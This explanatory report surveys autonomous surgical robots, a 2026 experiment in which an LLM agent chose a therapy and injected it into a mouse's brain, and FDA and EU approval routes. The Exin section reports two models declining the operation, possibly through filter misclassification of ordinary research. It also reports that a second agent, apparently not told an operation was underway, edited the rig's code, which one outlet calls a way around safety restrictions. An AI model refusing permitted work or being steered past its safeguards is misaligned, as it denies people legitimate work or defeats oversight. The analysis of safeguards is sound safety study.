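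The system had been tested extensively on phantoms, but two problems appeared in the pigs. The pressure inside the vessels was so low that they, especially the veins, collapsed under the probe and no longer looked like those in the training images. The slack walls also dented under the needle before it punctured them. Zevallos and colleagues want phantoms that reproduce these effects.

Having a person insert the guide-wire also provides a check on the robot. If the needle has gone into the vessel wall or out through the far side, the wire will often meet resistance, which an experienced clinician can feel before anyone puts a wide tube into the vessel.

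### A vein thinner than a hand's tremor

Surgeons would like to inject clot-dissolving drugs into retinal veins, but an eye surgeon's natural tremor, about 182 micrometres, is larger than the veins' average diameter of about 151 micrometres. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an autonomous system for these injections on the larger veins of chicken embryos in *A Deep Learning-Driven Autonomous System for Retinal Vein Cannulation*.

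The surgeon clicks on a target in the microscope image instead of describing it in words. One robot moves the needle there while a second holds the vein still. The system then switches to a scan that shows a cross-section of the tissue, and a neural network detects whether the needle is touching the vein. If not, the robot lowers the needle and checks again. Once the needle touches the vein, the robot drives it in quickly, and another network detects whether it has pierced the wall. If it hasn't, the robot pulls back by two-fifths of the puncture depth and tries again.

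The contact network was right in 98% of 200 test images, and the full system detected needle position and punctures with 85% accuracy. If the system falsely detects a puncture, the attempt ends with the needle still outside the vein, whereas if it misses one, the robot pushes again with the needle already inside, which could send the needle through the far wall.

The robot also stops moving sideways once the needle is within three pixels, or about 176 micrometres, of the target. This margin is small enough for the embryos' veins but larger than the width of an average retinal vein, so in a retina the robot could stop beside the target vein.

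### Three decisions about a balloon

In balloon angioplasty, the doctor steers a guidewire past the narrowed part of an artery, slides a balloon catheter over the wire and fills the balloon with fluid. The doctor must also decide how wide the balloon should be, how much pressure to use and how long to keep it inflated.

A balloon that is too small leaves the artery narrow, and one that is too large can tear it. In an artery 3 mm across, a 3.5 mm balloon stretches the circumference by about 17%. Pressure is a separate choice because many balloons widen further at higher pressures, and hard deposits may need higher pressure before they give way. Inflation time matters because an inflated balloon blocks blood flow to the tissue beyond it.

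Robots already help physicians navigate blood vessels. According to *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (Jianu, 2025), most leave every movement to the physician, who steers from a console away from the x-rays. CorPath GRX is a partial exception because it automates some movements. Researchers are now trying to automate the steering itself.

### Steering a wire into the right branch

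In *Towards Autonomous Soft Robotic Endovascular Navigation via Imitation Learning*, Barnes, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robotic guide-wire to reach an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of an artery. The work comes from Krieger's group and adapts the method behind the first Surgical Robot Transformer. A pump bends the guide-wire's soft tip by filling it with fluid, and a motor moves the guide-wire forwards and back.

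The set-up is much larger and simpler than the arteries of the brain. The tip is 5 mm wide, compared with less than 1 mm for real instruments, and it moves through flat, 3D-printed channels with a single fork. Software converts the picture from an overhead camera into a simulated x-ray. The channel walls appear only for a few seconds after the operator or the policy "injects" a simulated version of contrast, the dye that makes vessels show up on x-rays.

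The policy receives its goal as a pair of images. Each pixel inside the vessel holds its horizontal distance from the aneurysm in one image and its vertical distance in the other:

u = (x − x_a) / c and v = (y − y_a) / c,

where (x, y) is the pixel, (x_a, y_a) is the centre of the aneurysm and c scales the values. If c is 600 pixels, a point 150 pixels to the left of the aneurysm and level with it has u = −0.25 and v = 0. Every point in the vessel therefore indicates the direction of the target. A surgeon would choose the aneurysm on a picture, and no sentence is involved.

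People steered the robot through 647 demonstrations in 36 mazes. Of these demonstrations, 429 were recoveries that began with the tip in the wrong branch, past the target or about to buckle. The team collected 287 of the recoveries by having a person take over when the policy failed, a method called DAgger that was also used for SRT-H.

The table shows how the full policy and several reduced versions performed in new mazes. Some mazes rearranged parts from the training set, and others used shapes that were not in it.

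| Version | Rearranged parts | New shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 16 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| No recovery demonstrations | 7 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| No goal images | 7 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Absolute motor positions instead of relative movements | 13 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

The policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%, with a 95% interval from about 59% to 96%). The trials used only three new mazes, with repeated attempts at each target, so they are weaker evidence of how the policy would perform in unfamiliar arteries than trials in 18 different mazes would be. In a further test on a shape taken from a patient's vessels, it succeeded 75% of the time.

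The recovery demonstrations made the largest difference. This fits medical practice, where doctors often enter the wrong branch, pull back and try again. In an artery, though, every extra try is another chance to scrape or pierce the wall. Barnes and colleagues counted a trial as a success once the tip entered the aneurysm, where the wall of a real artery is often weakest. Because a printed channel cannot bleed, they counted a trial as a success however roughly the tip arrived.

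### An expert at the fork

A person can also choose which branch the catheter enters. In *Sample-Efficient Learning with Online Expert Correction for Autonomous Catheter Steering*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to steer a catheter through a silicone model of the arteries to the kidneys. Along simple stretches, the robot chose its own movements. When the tip reached a fork during training, an expert set its target position and direction by choosing an image of the catheter in the right pose.

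A separate controller then turned the catheter to match. It uses fuzzy logic, which lets a measurement belong partly to several categories. Suppose the tip is 15 degrees off. With categories centred on 0 and 20 degrees, each reaching 20 degrees to either side, this error counts as 25% "on target" and 75% "slightly off". If the rules for the two categories call for turns of 0 and 10 degrees, the controller combines them:

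0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 degrees.

The tip therefore turns more gently as it approaches the right direction, without an exact model of how the catheter bends.

The learning algorithm also changed the robot's reward during training. At first, the reward was mainly for good navigation. Later, a second reward for moving like an expert received up to half the weight. With both kinds of guidance, the robot settled on a reliable way of steering after 123 training runs, about 26% fewer than the standard algorithm needed, and its average position error was about 16% lower.

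The expert's help made learning faster, but it also meant the robot did not have to solve the hardest part of the task alone. The model was also transparent, and an ordinary camera filmed it throughout, so the robot always had a view of the vessel. Like Barnes and colleagues' robot, it received its instruction as a picture.

Both robots stopped before angioplasty. Neither had a balloon, so neither chose a balloon's size, pressure or timing. The robots that punctured vessels in pigs and chicken embryos did not make these decisions either. Someone else may have automated them, but a robot's success at steering a wire is not evidence that it can make them.

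### Supervising by x-ray

A surgeon using an endoscope normally sees the instrument and the tissue together, and can keep looking without harming the patient. An x-ray shows the wire, but it shows the vessel around the wire only while contrast dye is passing through. In Barnes and colleagues' imitation of x-ray imaging, the dye fills the vessels for four seconds before it fades, so if a doctor injected it every 20 seconds, the vessels would be fully visible for a fifth of the time.

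When contrast dye is no longer showing the vessels, doctors use a roadmap, a saved picture of the dye-filled vessels. It becomes less accurate as the patient moves or the wire pushes a vessel out of shape. Barnes and colleagues allowed for this by shifting the goal images by up to 3 mm and turning them by up to 3 degrees, so that the policy could not rely on them completely. A supervisor should also avoid relying completely on the roadmap, because a wire that appears to be inside the vessel may be pressing into its wall. The picture is also flat, so a tip that bends towards the viewer looks shorter rather than bent.

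More frequent checks would help, but Jianu notes that repeated contrast can damage the kidneys, especially in vulnerable patients, and that x-rays expose patients and staff to radiation.

Barnes and colleagues' policy chooses when to inject contrast. It reached the aneurysm in 15 of 18 trials in the new shapes, compared with 10 when the contrast timing was preset at 16 seconds and 9 when it was preset at 8 seconds. Only the difference from the 8-second timing was statistically significant. Letting the policy choose could save contrast, but the supervisor then sees the vessel only when the policy injects, and it may not inject if it has entered the wrong branch with high confidence. The supervisor would need a separate way to request an image.

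Force is even harder to supervise. The wire rubs against the vessel along its whole length, so a push from outside the body may bend it without moving the tip. The stored tension can release suddenly and send the tip forward. Physicians can feel some of this resistance when they hold the wire, but Jianu points out that most vascular robots give them no sense of touch. Jianu's navigation network was trained on force as well as images and movement, in a simulator that calculates the contact between the instrument and the vessel. Measuring the same forces in a patient is difficult because the instruments are thin.

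Doctors lean a wire against the vessel wall to turn it into a branch, and Barnes and colleagues designed their policy so that it could learn to do this too. The supervisor therefore cannot treat all contact with the wall as an error. But on an x-ray, useful contact may look much like the start of a perforation.

If the wire goes through the vessel wall, blood escapes into the surrounding tissue, out of view. The first sign may be contrast leaking at the next injection, or a fall in the patient's blood pressure. Stopping the motors then would not close the hole, and the bent wire could still be pushing on the wall.

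The safe response to a problem during balloon dilation depends on the cause. If the balloon has blocked the artery for too long, the doctor has to deflate it to restore blood flow. If the artery has burst, the doctor may need to keep the balloon inflated to seal the hole until someone can repair it.

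## A language-model agent operates on a mouse

In October 2026, Exin Therapeutics, a start-up in San Francisco, connected an LLM agent to a motorized rig for injecting the brains of mice. An agent is an LLM that can use software and equipment over many steps. Unlike the robots described so far, this agent chose the treatment it delivered. It picked one of 19 gene therapies for a mouse with epilepsy, decided where in the brain to put it and drove the needle there.

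The LLM was Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Exin had first tried two other Anthropic models, but neither would operate on the live animal. The agent did not suture or work on vessels, but the experiment shows how a general-purpose model can behave when equipment fails during an operation.

### What the agent decided

The rig holds the animal's head still and moves the needle to coordinates measured from bregma, a point where two seams of the skull meet. Exin gave the agent a spreadsheet of therapies and one aim, to reduce the mouse's seizures.

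According to MeteoWeb's *Un agente IA ha scelto una terapia e l'ha iniettata nel cervello* (2026), the agent first studied how seizures develop in this kind of mouse, then chose a therapy that strengthens an inhibitory signal. ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר* identifies the signal as GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells, and the target as the lateral entorhinal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to this type of seizure. The agent rejected a second region because it judged the effects there too unreliable and because an earlier study had failed.

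The agent averaged coordinates from three papers after checking which landmarks they used. Without that check, an average can be meaningless. A depth of 4.0 mm below the skull's surface and one of 3.6 mm below the brain's surface could describe the same spot, but their average, 3.8 mm, would be wrong whichever surface it was measured from.

The agent also set the volume, speed and waiting times. It injected 250 nanolitres, a quarter of a cubic millimetre, over about five minutes. It recorded 32 observations through a camera during the operation. In one, it noted that 37.5 nanolitres had gone in and that it could see no bleeding or backflow.

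Tom's Hardware's *AI agent used to perform controversial brain surgery on a mouse* quotes Gabriel Ocana-Santero, Exin's co-founder and chief executive, as saying that existing surgical robots are mechanically better than the rig but that a human always decided what they should do. On the scale from 0 to 5, an agent that proposes a plan for a person to approve fits Level 3, but choosing the therapy is closer to the medical decisions of Level 4.

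### One mouse and a company's account

Ocana-Santero described the experiment in a thread on X and in an interview with *Wired*. Later news reports mostly repeat his account, so their agreement does not confirm it. He also has a commercial interest in the result, since Exin develops treatments for brain disorders using AI and large numbers of mouse studies, according to *Exin Therapeutics*, a profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

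At the end of October, Exin was planning to publish a technical report, according to Infobae's *Un agente de IA eligió una terapia y la inyectó* (2026). MeteoWeb noted in November that the experiment had no peer-reviewed paper and no control group. Ocana-Santero says he knows of no earlier agent that chose a treatment and a brain target and then delivered the treatment to a living mammal, but nobody has independently verified that this was the first.

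The evidence is strongest for the injection itself. Exin's video shows the mouse moving normally in its enclosure afterwards. Still, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 2.5%, calculated with the exact method used for SuFIA's results.

There is no evidence yet that the therapy works. Exin was still waiting for it to take effect when the first reports appeared. In December, IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* described a second experiment on the same mouse. For three nights, Claude Opus 5 chose pictures and sounds to present to the mouse, predicted its responses and compared the predictions with recordings of its brain signals and movements. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night. Brain recordings can reveal seizures, but the report gives no seizure count.

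Fewer seizures in the mouse would not show that the therapy worked, because seizures can vary from week to week without treatment. They also would not show that the agent chose well, because Exin drew up the list and several of the other 18 therapies might have worked as well or better. A proper test would compare groups of mice that received the agent's choice, an expert's choice, a random choice from the list or a dummy injection. The people counting seizures would not know which treatment each mouse had received.

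### Who could stop the needle

A veterinary surgeon opened the skull while the agent watched through the camera. Exin did not let the agent do this step because a mistake could seriously injure the animal. The company is experimenting with AI-controlled skull opening but does not yet consider it safe enough for live animals, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agente IA opera il cervello di un topo, ma Claude si rifiuta*.

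Next, the agent had to submit its injection plan for human approval. The veterinarian also had to approve each irreversible step during the operation. A pause for approval is most valuable before the needle pierces the brain or the therapy enters the tissue, because nobody can undo either step. But the approval also depends on the information behind it. A veterinarian can see whether the needle is over the opening in the skull, but may have no quick way to check an average taken from three papers.

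Software limits applied even to approved moves. They blocked positions outside the rig's range and capped the volume of fluid. Exin also barred the agent from changing the rig's code, so it could not remove the limits. Tom's Hardware reports that even the human operators could not bypass them. The volume cap is particularly useful because it restricts the damage from a bad decision even when no one recognizes that the decision is bad.

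Finally, the veterinarian had a physical switch that cut power to every motor and did not depend on the agent or any other software. Pressing it during the injection would have stopped the needle but left it in the brain until a person removed it by hand. *ИИ-агент выбрал генную терапию и ввёл её в мозг мыши с эпилепсией* (2026) reports that a human surgeon closed the wound after the injection.

### A target of 34 mm on a 30 mm axis

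NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* describes the fault most fully. After a disconnection, the system tried to move the needle to a calculated position of 34 mm on one axis. The axis could travel only 30 mm, so the software blocked the move. The agent reported that the needle was still at bregma and declined to try again.

The team reset the reference point and asked the agent to continue, but the calculated position was still out of range. "That rules out a stale zero reference," the agent replied, and it declined a third attempt. The error occurred because someone had moved the rig by hand during an earlier pause, leaving the controller with the wrong position. Resetting the zero presumably failed because the new zero was based on that same wrong position.

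Several reports credit the agent with catching the error, but in NDTV's account the range check caught it first. If the agent had tried again, the check would have blocked that move too. The agent contributed by not working around the check. A model trying to finish the task might have changed the target from 34 mm to 30 mm, which would have passed the check and sent the needle to a position nobody had chosen.

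The range check worked only because the error was large. If the correct target were at 24 mm on the axis, a 10 mm error in the controller's position would put the calculated target at 34 mm, and the check would block it. A 5 mm error would put the target at 29 mm, which the check would allow. The check would miss any error of up to 6 mm in that direction, and a mouse's brain is only about 10 mm wide.

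The table compares what happened with what would probably have happened if the error had been 1 mm, giving a target of 25 mm.

| Safeguard | Calculated target of 34 mm | Calculated target of 25 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the plan | No help, because the fault was in the rig's position | No help, for the same reason |
| Range check | Blocked the move | Would have allowed it |
| Agent | Declined to retry after the move failed | Would have had no failed move to respond to |
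| Veterinarian's approval before the needle entered | Not needed | Could have caught the error, if 1 mm was visible |
| Power switch | Not needed | Useful only if someone noticed the error |

If nobody had noticed, the needle would have entered the brain 1 mm from the target, and the agent would have injected the correct volume at the correct speed into the wrong tissue. Its camera checks for bleeding could all have looked normal. Exin might then have concluded that the therapy did not work.

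This assumes that the rig would have gone to the wrong place. If the software calculated each move from the needle's current position, and the needle really was at bregma, the move itself might have been correct and only the range check wrong. The published details are not enough to tell.

A better safeguard would address the cause by having the controller refuse further commands after any manual movement until the rig has measured its position again. The rig could do this by driving each axis to its end stop with the needle well clear of the animal. The same precaution would suit a surgical robot after a takeover, because moving an arm by hand to prevent one injury could otherwise lead to another when the robot resumes.

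### Repairing the code during the operation

Accounts conflict on who corrected the code. NDTV reports that the team did so manually, and Infobae notes that the technology site The Decoder also says the researcher did it. In Wired's version, a second agent, running on Opus 5, made the change without being told that an operation was in progress. The Sonnet agent had recognized that the calculated position was wrong but would not edit the code because its instructions prohibited it.

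MeteoWeb regards the missing information as a deliberate way around Opus 5's safety restrictions. ynet is more cautious, noting that the second agent was asked to change software, not to inject a mouse, so this was not necessarily a direct way around the refusal. If Wired's version is right, the second agent was not told that the code would next move a needle into a living brain, a fact that would give any careful programmer a reason to make the smallest possible change and ask for a test first.

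AI-written changes entered the operation even though one agent was barred from editing the code. The restriction was still worthwhile, because the agent directing the needle could not by itself change the rules for moving it. But the code repair needed its own approval and a test away from the animal.

The operation took just over an hour, compared with the usual 45 minutes. TecnoAndroid attributes the delay to the exchange with the second agent, while Felesteen's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يجري جراحة في دماغ فأر حي باستخدام ذراع آلية* attributes it to waiting for human approvals. Both safeguards and repairs keep the animal under anaesthetic for longer.

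### The models that declined

Exin first tried Opus 5.5, the most capable of the three models. NDTV and Tom's Hardware report that it refused as soon as it recognized a biological experiment. ynet and TecnoAndroid, which follow Wired's account, report that it planned the experiment and refused only when it had to guide the needle. A refusal that late could come when the animal is already under anaesthetic, while an earlier one only delays the team.

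Opus 5 completed a rehearsal with water and graph paper but declined to operate on the mouse. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that starting something it couldn't finish on an anesthetized animal was worse than not starting. It explained that its output had been cut off when it began to write the surgical plan, and that the same thing might happen while the needle was in the brain.

This could describe a separate filter that blocks the model's output on certain biological topics. An LLM's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment. ynet warns against concluding that one model developed a conscience and the other did not, because differences in training, instructions and safety mechanisms could explain why they behaved differently.

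If Opus 5 was right about the interruptions, its decision was sensible. Suppose each of 32 responses during an operation had a 1% chance of being cut off. The chance of at least one interruption would be

1 − 0.99^32 ≈ 0.28,

or more than one in four. The rehearsal could not rule this out. A filter that reacts to surgery on a live animal may never react to water and graph paper, so a model can pass every practice run and still stop during the real operation.

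Refusing beforehand did not protect the mouse from the experiment, because Exin switched to a model that agreed. A team that keeps trying models until one accepts may end up with the one least likely to raise a justified objection. The refusals may also have been mistaken. Treating epilepsy in mice is ordinary medical research, and if a filter misclassified it as dangerous biology, the main effect was to give the operation to a less capable model.

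A refusal during the operation can be safe or dangerous depending on where the needle is. When Sonnet 5 declined to retry, the needle was still at bregma, so the team had time to investigate. If the model had stopped after 37.5 nanolitres, the mouse would have received 15% of the dose and still had a needle in its brain. Similarly, SuFIA can hand back control safely only if someone is ready to take over and knows how to finish or withdraw.

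The agent should therefore have wide freedom to refuse commands before the needle enters and much less afterwards. Once the needle is inside, "stop" needs a precise meaning, such as ending the injection, holding still for a set time and withdrawing along the same path. An ordinary program can run this sequence without the LLM, and the veterinarian should be able to start it with a button.

### A supplier outside the operating room

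Ocana-Santero had not expected Opus 5 to refuse, and he wrote in a thread covered by NDTV that he had never encountered anything like it. Infobae reports that Sonnet 5's refusal during the operation also frustrated him and made him aware of how much a team can come to depend on these models when time is limited.

The dependence extends to the supplier. Anthropic can retrain a model, change the filters around it or withdraw it, and a customer may learn of the change only when the model behaves differently. An update could make a model refuse a procedure it had completed many times. Or it could make a model that used to stop after a blocked move look for a way around the block. The second change might be harder to notice because operations would seem to run more smoothly.

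Anthropic published a framework in August on how its models may interact with the physical world, according to TecnoAndroid. Such rules can prevent misuse, and Anthropic has good reason to tighten them when it discovers a danger. But it cannot see every operation in progress, and a restriction that makes sense for a new request could cause harm if it takes effect while a needle is in the brain.

A laboratory could reduce the risk by insisting on a fixed version of the model and its filters, and by repeating its tests before accepting an update. Running an open model on its own computer would prevent remote changes and network failures, but would also make the laboratory responsible for any safety restrictions that the supplier normally provides. Exin is testing Grok and other models, which could give it a substitute if one supplier withdraws access. Switching models during an operation would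 still be risky, because the replacement would take over without having monitored the operation up to that point.

For an injection, the simplest solution is for the LLM to choose the therapy, target, volume, speed and waiting times before the needle enters, and for a fixed program to carry out the approved plan. The LLM can still monitor the camera feed and recommend stopping, but withdrawing the needle safely no longer depends on its next response. This approach is harder to use for suturing, because each stitch shifts the tissue for the next. If the LLM has to revise the plan after every stitch, it must remain available until the join is closed, or a surgeon must finish the join.

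## Getting an autonomous surgical robot approved in the United States and the European Union

STAR, SutureBot and SRT-H are research robots, and a company would have to satisfy regulators before selling one like them. Suppose a company has built a robot that sutures on a typed command. The surgeon types "close this cut with five stitches, 3 mm apart", an LLM from an outside supplier turns the command into a plan, and software draws the planned stitches on the camera image. If the surgeon approves them, the robot sews while the surgeon watches and can stop it. This robot is at Level 3 on the autonomy scale.

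In the United States, a manufacturer would apply to the FDA. In the European Union, it would apply to a notified body, an independent organization designated by a national authority to assess products. Neither system has a separate route for autonomous robots or a rule on how to test a robot that accepts any sentence a surgeon might type.

### Three routes through the FDA

The FDA cleared the first surgical robot, a camera-holding arm called AESOP, as a Class II (moderate-risk) device in 1993. Lee and colleagues report that the agency has regulated surgical robots in that class ever since.

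Most Class II devices take the 510(k) route, in which the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

The typed-command robot has no obvious predicate. Surgeons already suture with teleoperated robots, so the intended use is familiar, but those robots do not interpret text. Under 510(k), a new device may use different technology only if the difference does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Text commands do raise a different safety question, because the robot could misinterpret a phrase and suture the wrong tissue.

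The De Novo route is for devices that have no predicate but whose risks the FDA considers low or moderate. If the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as the predicate for later ones. The FDA also sets "special controls", requirements that later devices of the same type must meet. The first company to get a language-controlled suturing robot through De Novo would therefore influence how its competitors must test theirs.

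Premarket approval is the strictest route and applies to Class III devices, which carry the highest risk. The company has to prove safety and effectiveness with its own evidence, normally including clinical trials. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that robots at Levels 4 and 5 will need premarket approval, and they worry that the time and cost could shut out smaller companies. They also note a concern that such robots might count as practising medicine, which the FDA largely does not regulate.

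De Novo looks like the most likely route for the typed-command robot, provided the company keeps the intended use narrow. Closing a skin cut would be much easier to defend as moderate risk than joining two ends of an artery.

A company could also try to reach the same point in small steps. It might first get clearance for a robot that sews one stitch where the surgeon has marked it, then for one that proposes a whole row of stitches, then for one that takes the request in words. Each version could cite the previous one as its predicate, although the last would have little in common with the first. Lee and colleagues call this "predicate creep" and report that other researchers have identified it in surgical robotics.

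### What the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 FDA database records and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and December 2023, including older robots with new capabilities. They rated 42 (86%) at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2, three (6%) at Level 3 and none higher. Forty-four took the 510(k) route and five took De Novo. The table lists the seven robots above Level 1.

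| Robot | Level | What it automates | Route | First cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Set movements that help a doctor steer instruments through arteries | 510(k) | 2012 |
| Senhance | 2 | Camera control | 510(k) | 2017 |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removing prostate tissue with a waterjet, following a treatment map | De Novo | 2017 |
| TMINI | 2 | Correcting for the surgeon's hand movements in knee surgery | 510(k) | 2023 |
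| Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | Proposing a prostate biopsy plan and positioning the needle guide | 510(k) | 2011 |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Tracking and harvesting hair follicles | 510(k) | 2011 |
| TSolution One | 3 | Planning and milling bone for a joint implant | 510(k) | 2015 |

None of the seven devices can suture. AquaBeam is the most useful precedent because it removes soft tissue according to a plan and reached the market through the FDA's De Novo pathway. But it uses a waterjet, which does not have to grip the tissue or pass a needle through it, and its operator does not direct it with text commands.

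The FDA's term for surgical robots fits autonomous ones poorly. Since 2015 the agency has preferred "robotically-assisted surgical devices" on the grounds that the surgeon directly and continuously controls every cleared system. Surgeons control a da Vinci this way, but not a robot that mills bone while they watch a monitor.

Only 19 of the 49 robots (39%) had clinical test data in their records. These included all three Level 3 robots, three of the four at Level 2, and 13 of the 42 at Level 1. Although there were few robots at the higher levels, a company with a more autonomous robot should probably expect to need clinical evidence even if the robot doesn't need premarket approval. The company should also describe its software consistently, since Lee and colleagues found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning that did not appear in the FDA summaries.

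There is less precedent for the language model. The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 AI-enabled devices authorized in the United States and finds that none appears to use generative AI, which produces new text or images. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites an UpDoc device that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in December 2025. It uses an LLM under a clinician's supervision. The two sources may use different dates or definitions. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, says the device is conversational but follows a fixed protocol, so the LLM does not decide the treatment freely.

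### Changing the model after clearance

A company normally has to return to the FDA before it significantly changes a device. This is an obstacle for learned software, which makers expect to retrain as they collect data. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorize particular changes in advance, as part of the original application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The plan can accompany any of the three routes (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

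Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, gives the three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. For the suturing robot, the company might plan to retrain the network that picks up the needle every six months. It could commit to 300 test pickups on phantoms and install the new version only if all of them succeed. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of passing would be

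0.99^300 ≈ 0.05,

so a pass would be good evidence that the new network fails less often than that. The impact assessment would have to cover the rest of the stitch too, since a network that grips the needle in a slightly different place could make the next movement worse.

Test conditions also have to resemble those in a hospital. SutureBot's smallest network performed worse when researchers retested it with worn instruments, and a test plan that specified only new instruments could miss such a drop in performance.

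A plan for the LLM is harder to write because the company can describe its own retraining but may not know what its supplier will change next year. The FDA told its advisory committee that the general-purpose models inside these devices may not be medical devices themselves, and that their developers intend to change them rapidly. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* also lists prompts, guardrails and the user interface as parts that can change. A new line in the standing prompt could change how the robot interprets "a bit closer" without any retraining.

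Using a fixed version of the LLM would only delay the problem until the company wanted to update the model. The FDA has suggested a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would confidentially describe its training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Innolitics reports that the FDA sees "limited incentive to disclose", and a supplier with few medical customers may well not submit one.

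### How the FDA might assess generative AI

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working life (Bloomberg Law, *Drug, Medical Device Makers Get FDA Draft Guidance on AI Usage*, 2025). Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is more relevant to language models but has no legal force. The FDA published the paper to collect feedback and included 26 questions (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). MedTech Dive reported at the time that the FDA's device centre had not yet proposed any policy specific to generative AI.

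The paper starts with a grid whose axes are how independently the software acts (from giving information, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone) and how much harm a wrong output could do. A robot that sutures under supervision would be well along the first axis and, if it works on blood vessels, near the top of the second. The examples that Innolitics reports concern advice, prescriptions and emergency orders, so it is not clear how much the FDA has considered a language model that moves a needle.

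The higher a device sits on the grid, the more evidence the FDA would expect. The FDA modelled this evidence on how physicians are trained and examined. It reasons that nobody can test an open-ended device on every possible case, just as nobody tests a doctor on every case. The evidence would start with many tests outside the clinic, on the complete device and not on the LLM alone. Innolitics lists ten abilities to test, and the right-hand column below shows how a company might test six of them for suturing.

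| Ability | A possible test for the suturing robot |
|---|---|
| Staying within its purpose | Ask it to remove a tumour, which it should refuse, then ask for an unusual but legitimate stitch, which it should not |
| Recognizing uncertainty | Type "close the vessel" with two vessels in view and check that it asks which one |
| Handling measurements | Ask for spacing of "3 mm", "0.3 cm" and just "3" |
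| Robustness | Repeat one command 100 times, then reword it |
| Performance across groups | Use commands from surgeons with different first languages |
| Acting over several steps | Report that the gripper has not closed and check that it stops before driving the needle |

The last ability also includes pausing for human approval before doing anything irreversible. In suturing, a person could approve the row of stitches and then each puncture, as was done with STAR in live pigs.

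Some devices would then need confirmation in clinical settings. One of the FDA's options, shadow deployment, would suit the language part of the robot well. The software would plan stitches from the surgeon's requests during ordinary operations, but its plans would stay hidden and the robot's arms would not move. Researchers could compare these plans with what the surgeon did. This would show whether the robot understands real requests, but not whether its stitches hold.

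The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after a device goes on sale. Innolitics strongly favours this approach and proposed it to the FDA in 2024. It argues that a study before launch measures one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring can detect problems that nobody predicted. This is reasonable for software that drafts advice, because a clinician can check the advice before acting on it. It is less suitable for a suturing robot, because monitoring would often detect a problem only after a patient's sutured join had leaked.

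### One European assessment under two laws

Two laws would apply to the robot in the European Union. The Medical Device Regulation covers the robot's safety as a device, including its clinical evidence, manufacture and monitoring after sale. The 2024 AI Act adds duties for AI systems classed as high-risk.

In the European Union, AI is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and if the product needs assessment by a third party. A robot that sews tissue meets the second condition because a notified body has to assess it. The first condition became more complicated with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for convenience, automation or user assistance, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. The company could not exclude typed commands by describing them as a more convenient way to operate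 the robot, because the Omnibus also classes AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health. If the AI confused left and right, a single misplaced stitch could harm the patient.

The company would go through a single assessment under the medical device procedure, in which the notified body would also check the AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Notified bodies for medical devices can do this work if national authorities have assessed their competence, but they must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Their applications must specify which kinds of AI they can assess, and the official list has separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as AI agents.

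The AI Act also requires the robot's maker and the LLM's supplier to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide, so that the maker can meet its own duties. The Omnibus exempts some free and open-source components from this requirement, but not general-purpose models. A European company would therefore have a legal basis for demanding information and access that suppliers would provide only voluntarily under the FDA's proposed master file.

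### What the Omnibus changed, and when

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it did this because technical standards and national preparations were late.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | The European Commission must specify where product laws can replace particular AI Act duties |
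| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

Where the Medical Device Regulation already gives equal protection, the Commission can limit the matching duty in the AI Act, including the duty of human oversight. Its deadline is in 2027, so a company designing a robot now cannot yet be sure which version of these duties it will face. Machinery has already moved into a group of products to which most of the AI Act does not directly apply, and medical devices might follow. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 to make the device rules the primary framework for medical devices.

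If a company lawfully sells one unit of a robot before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals. Those systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

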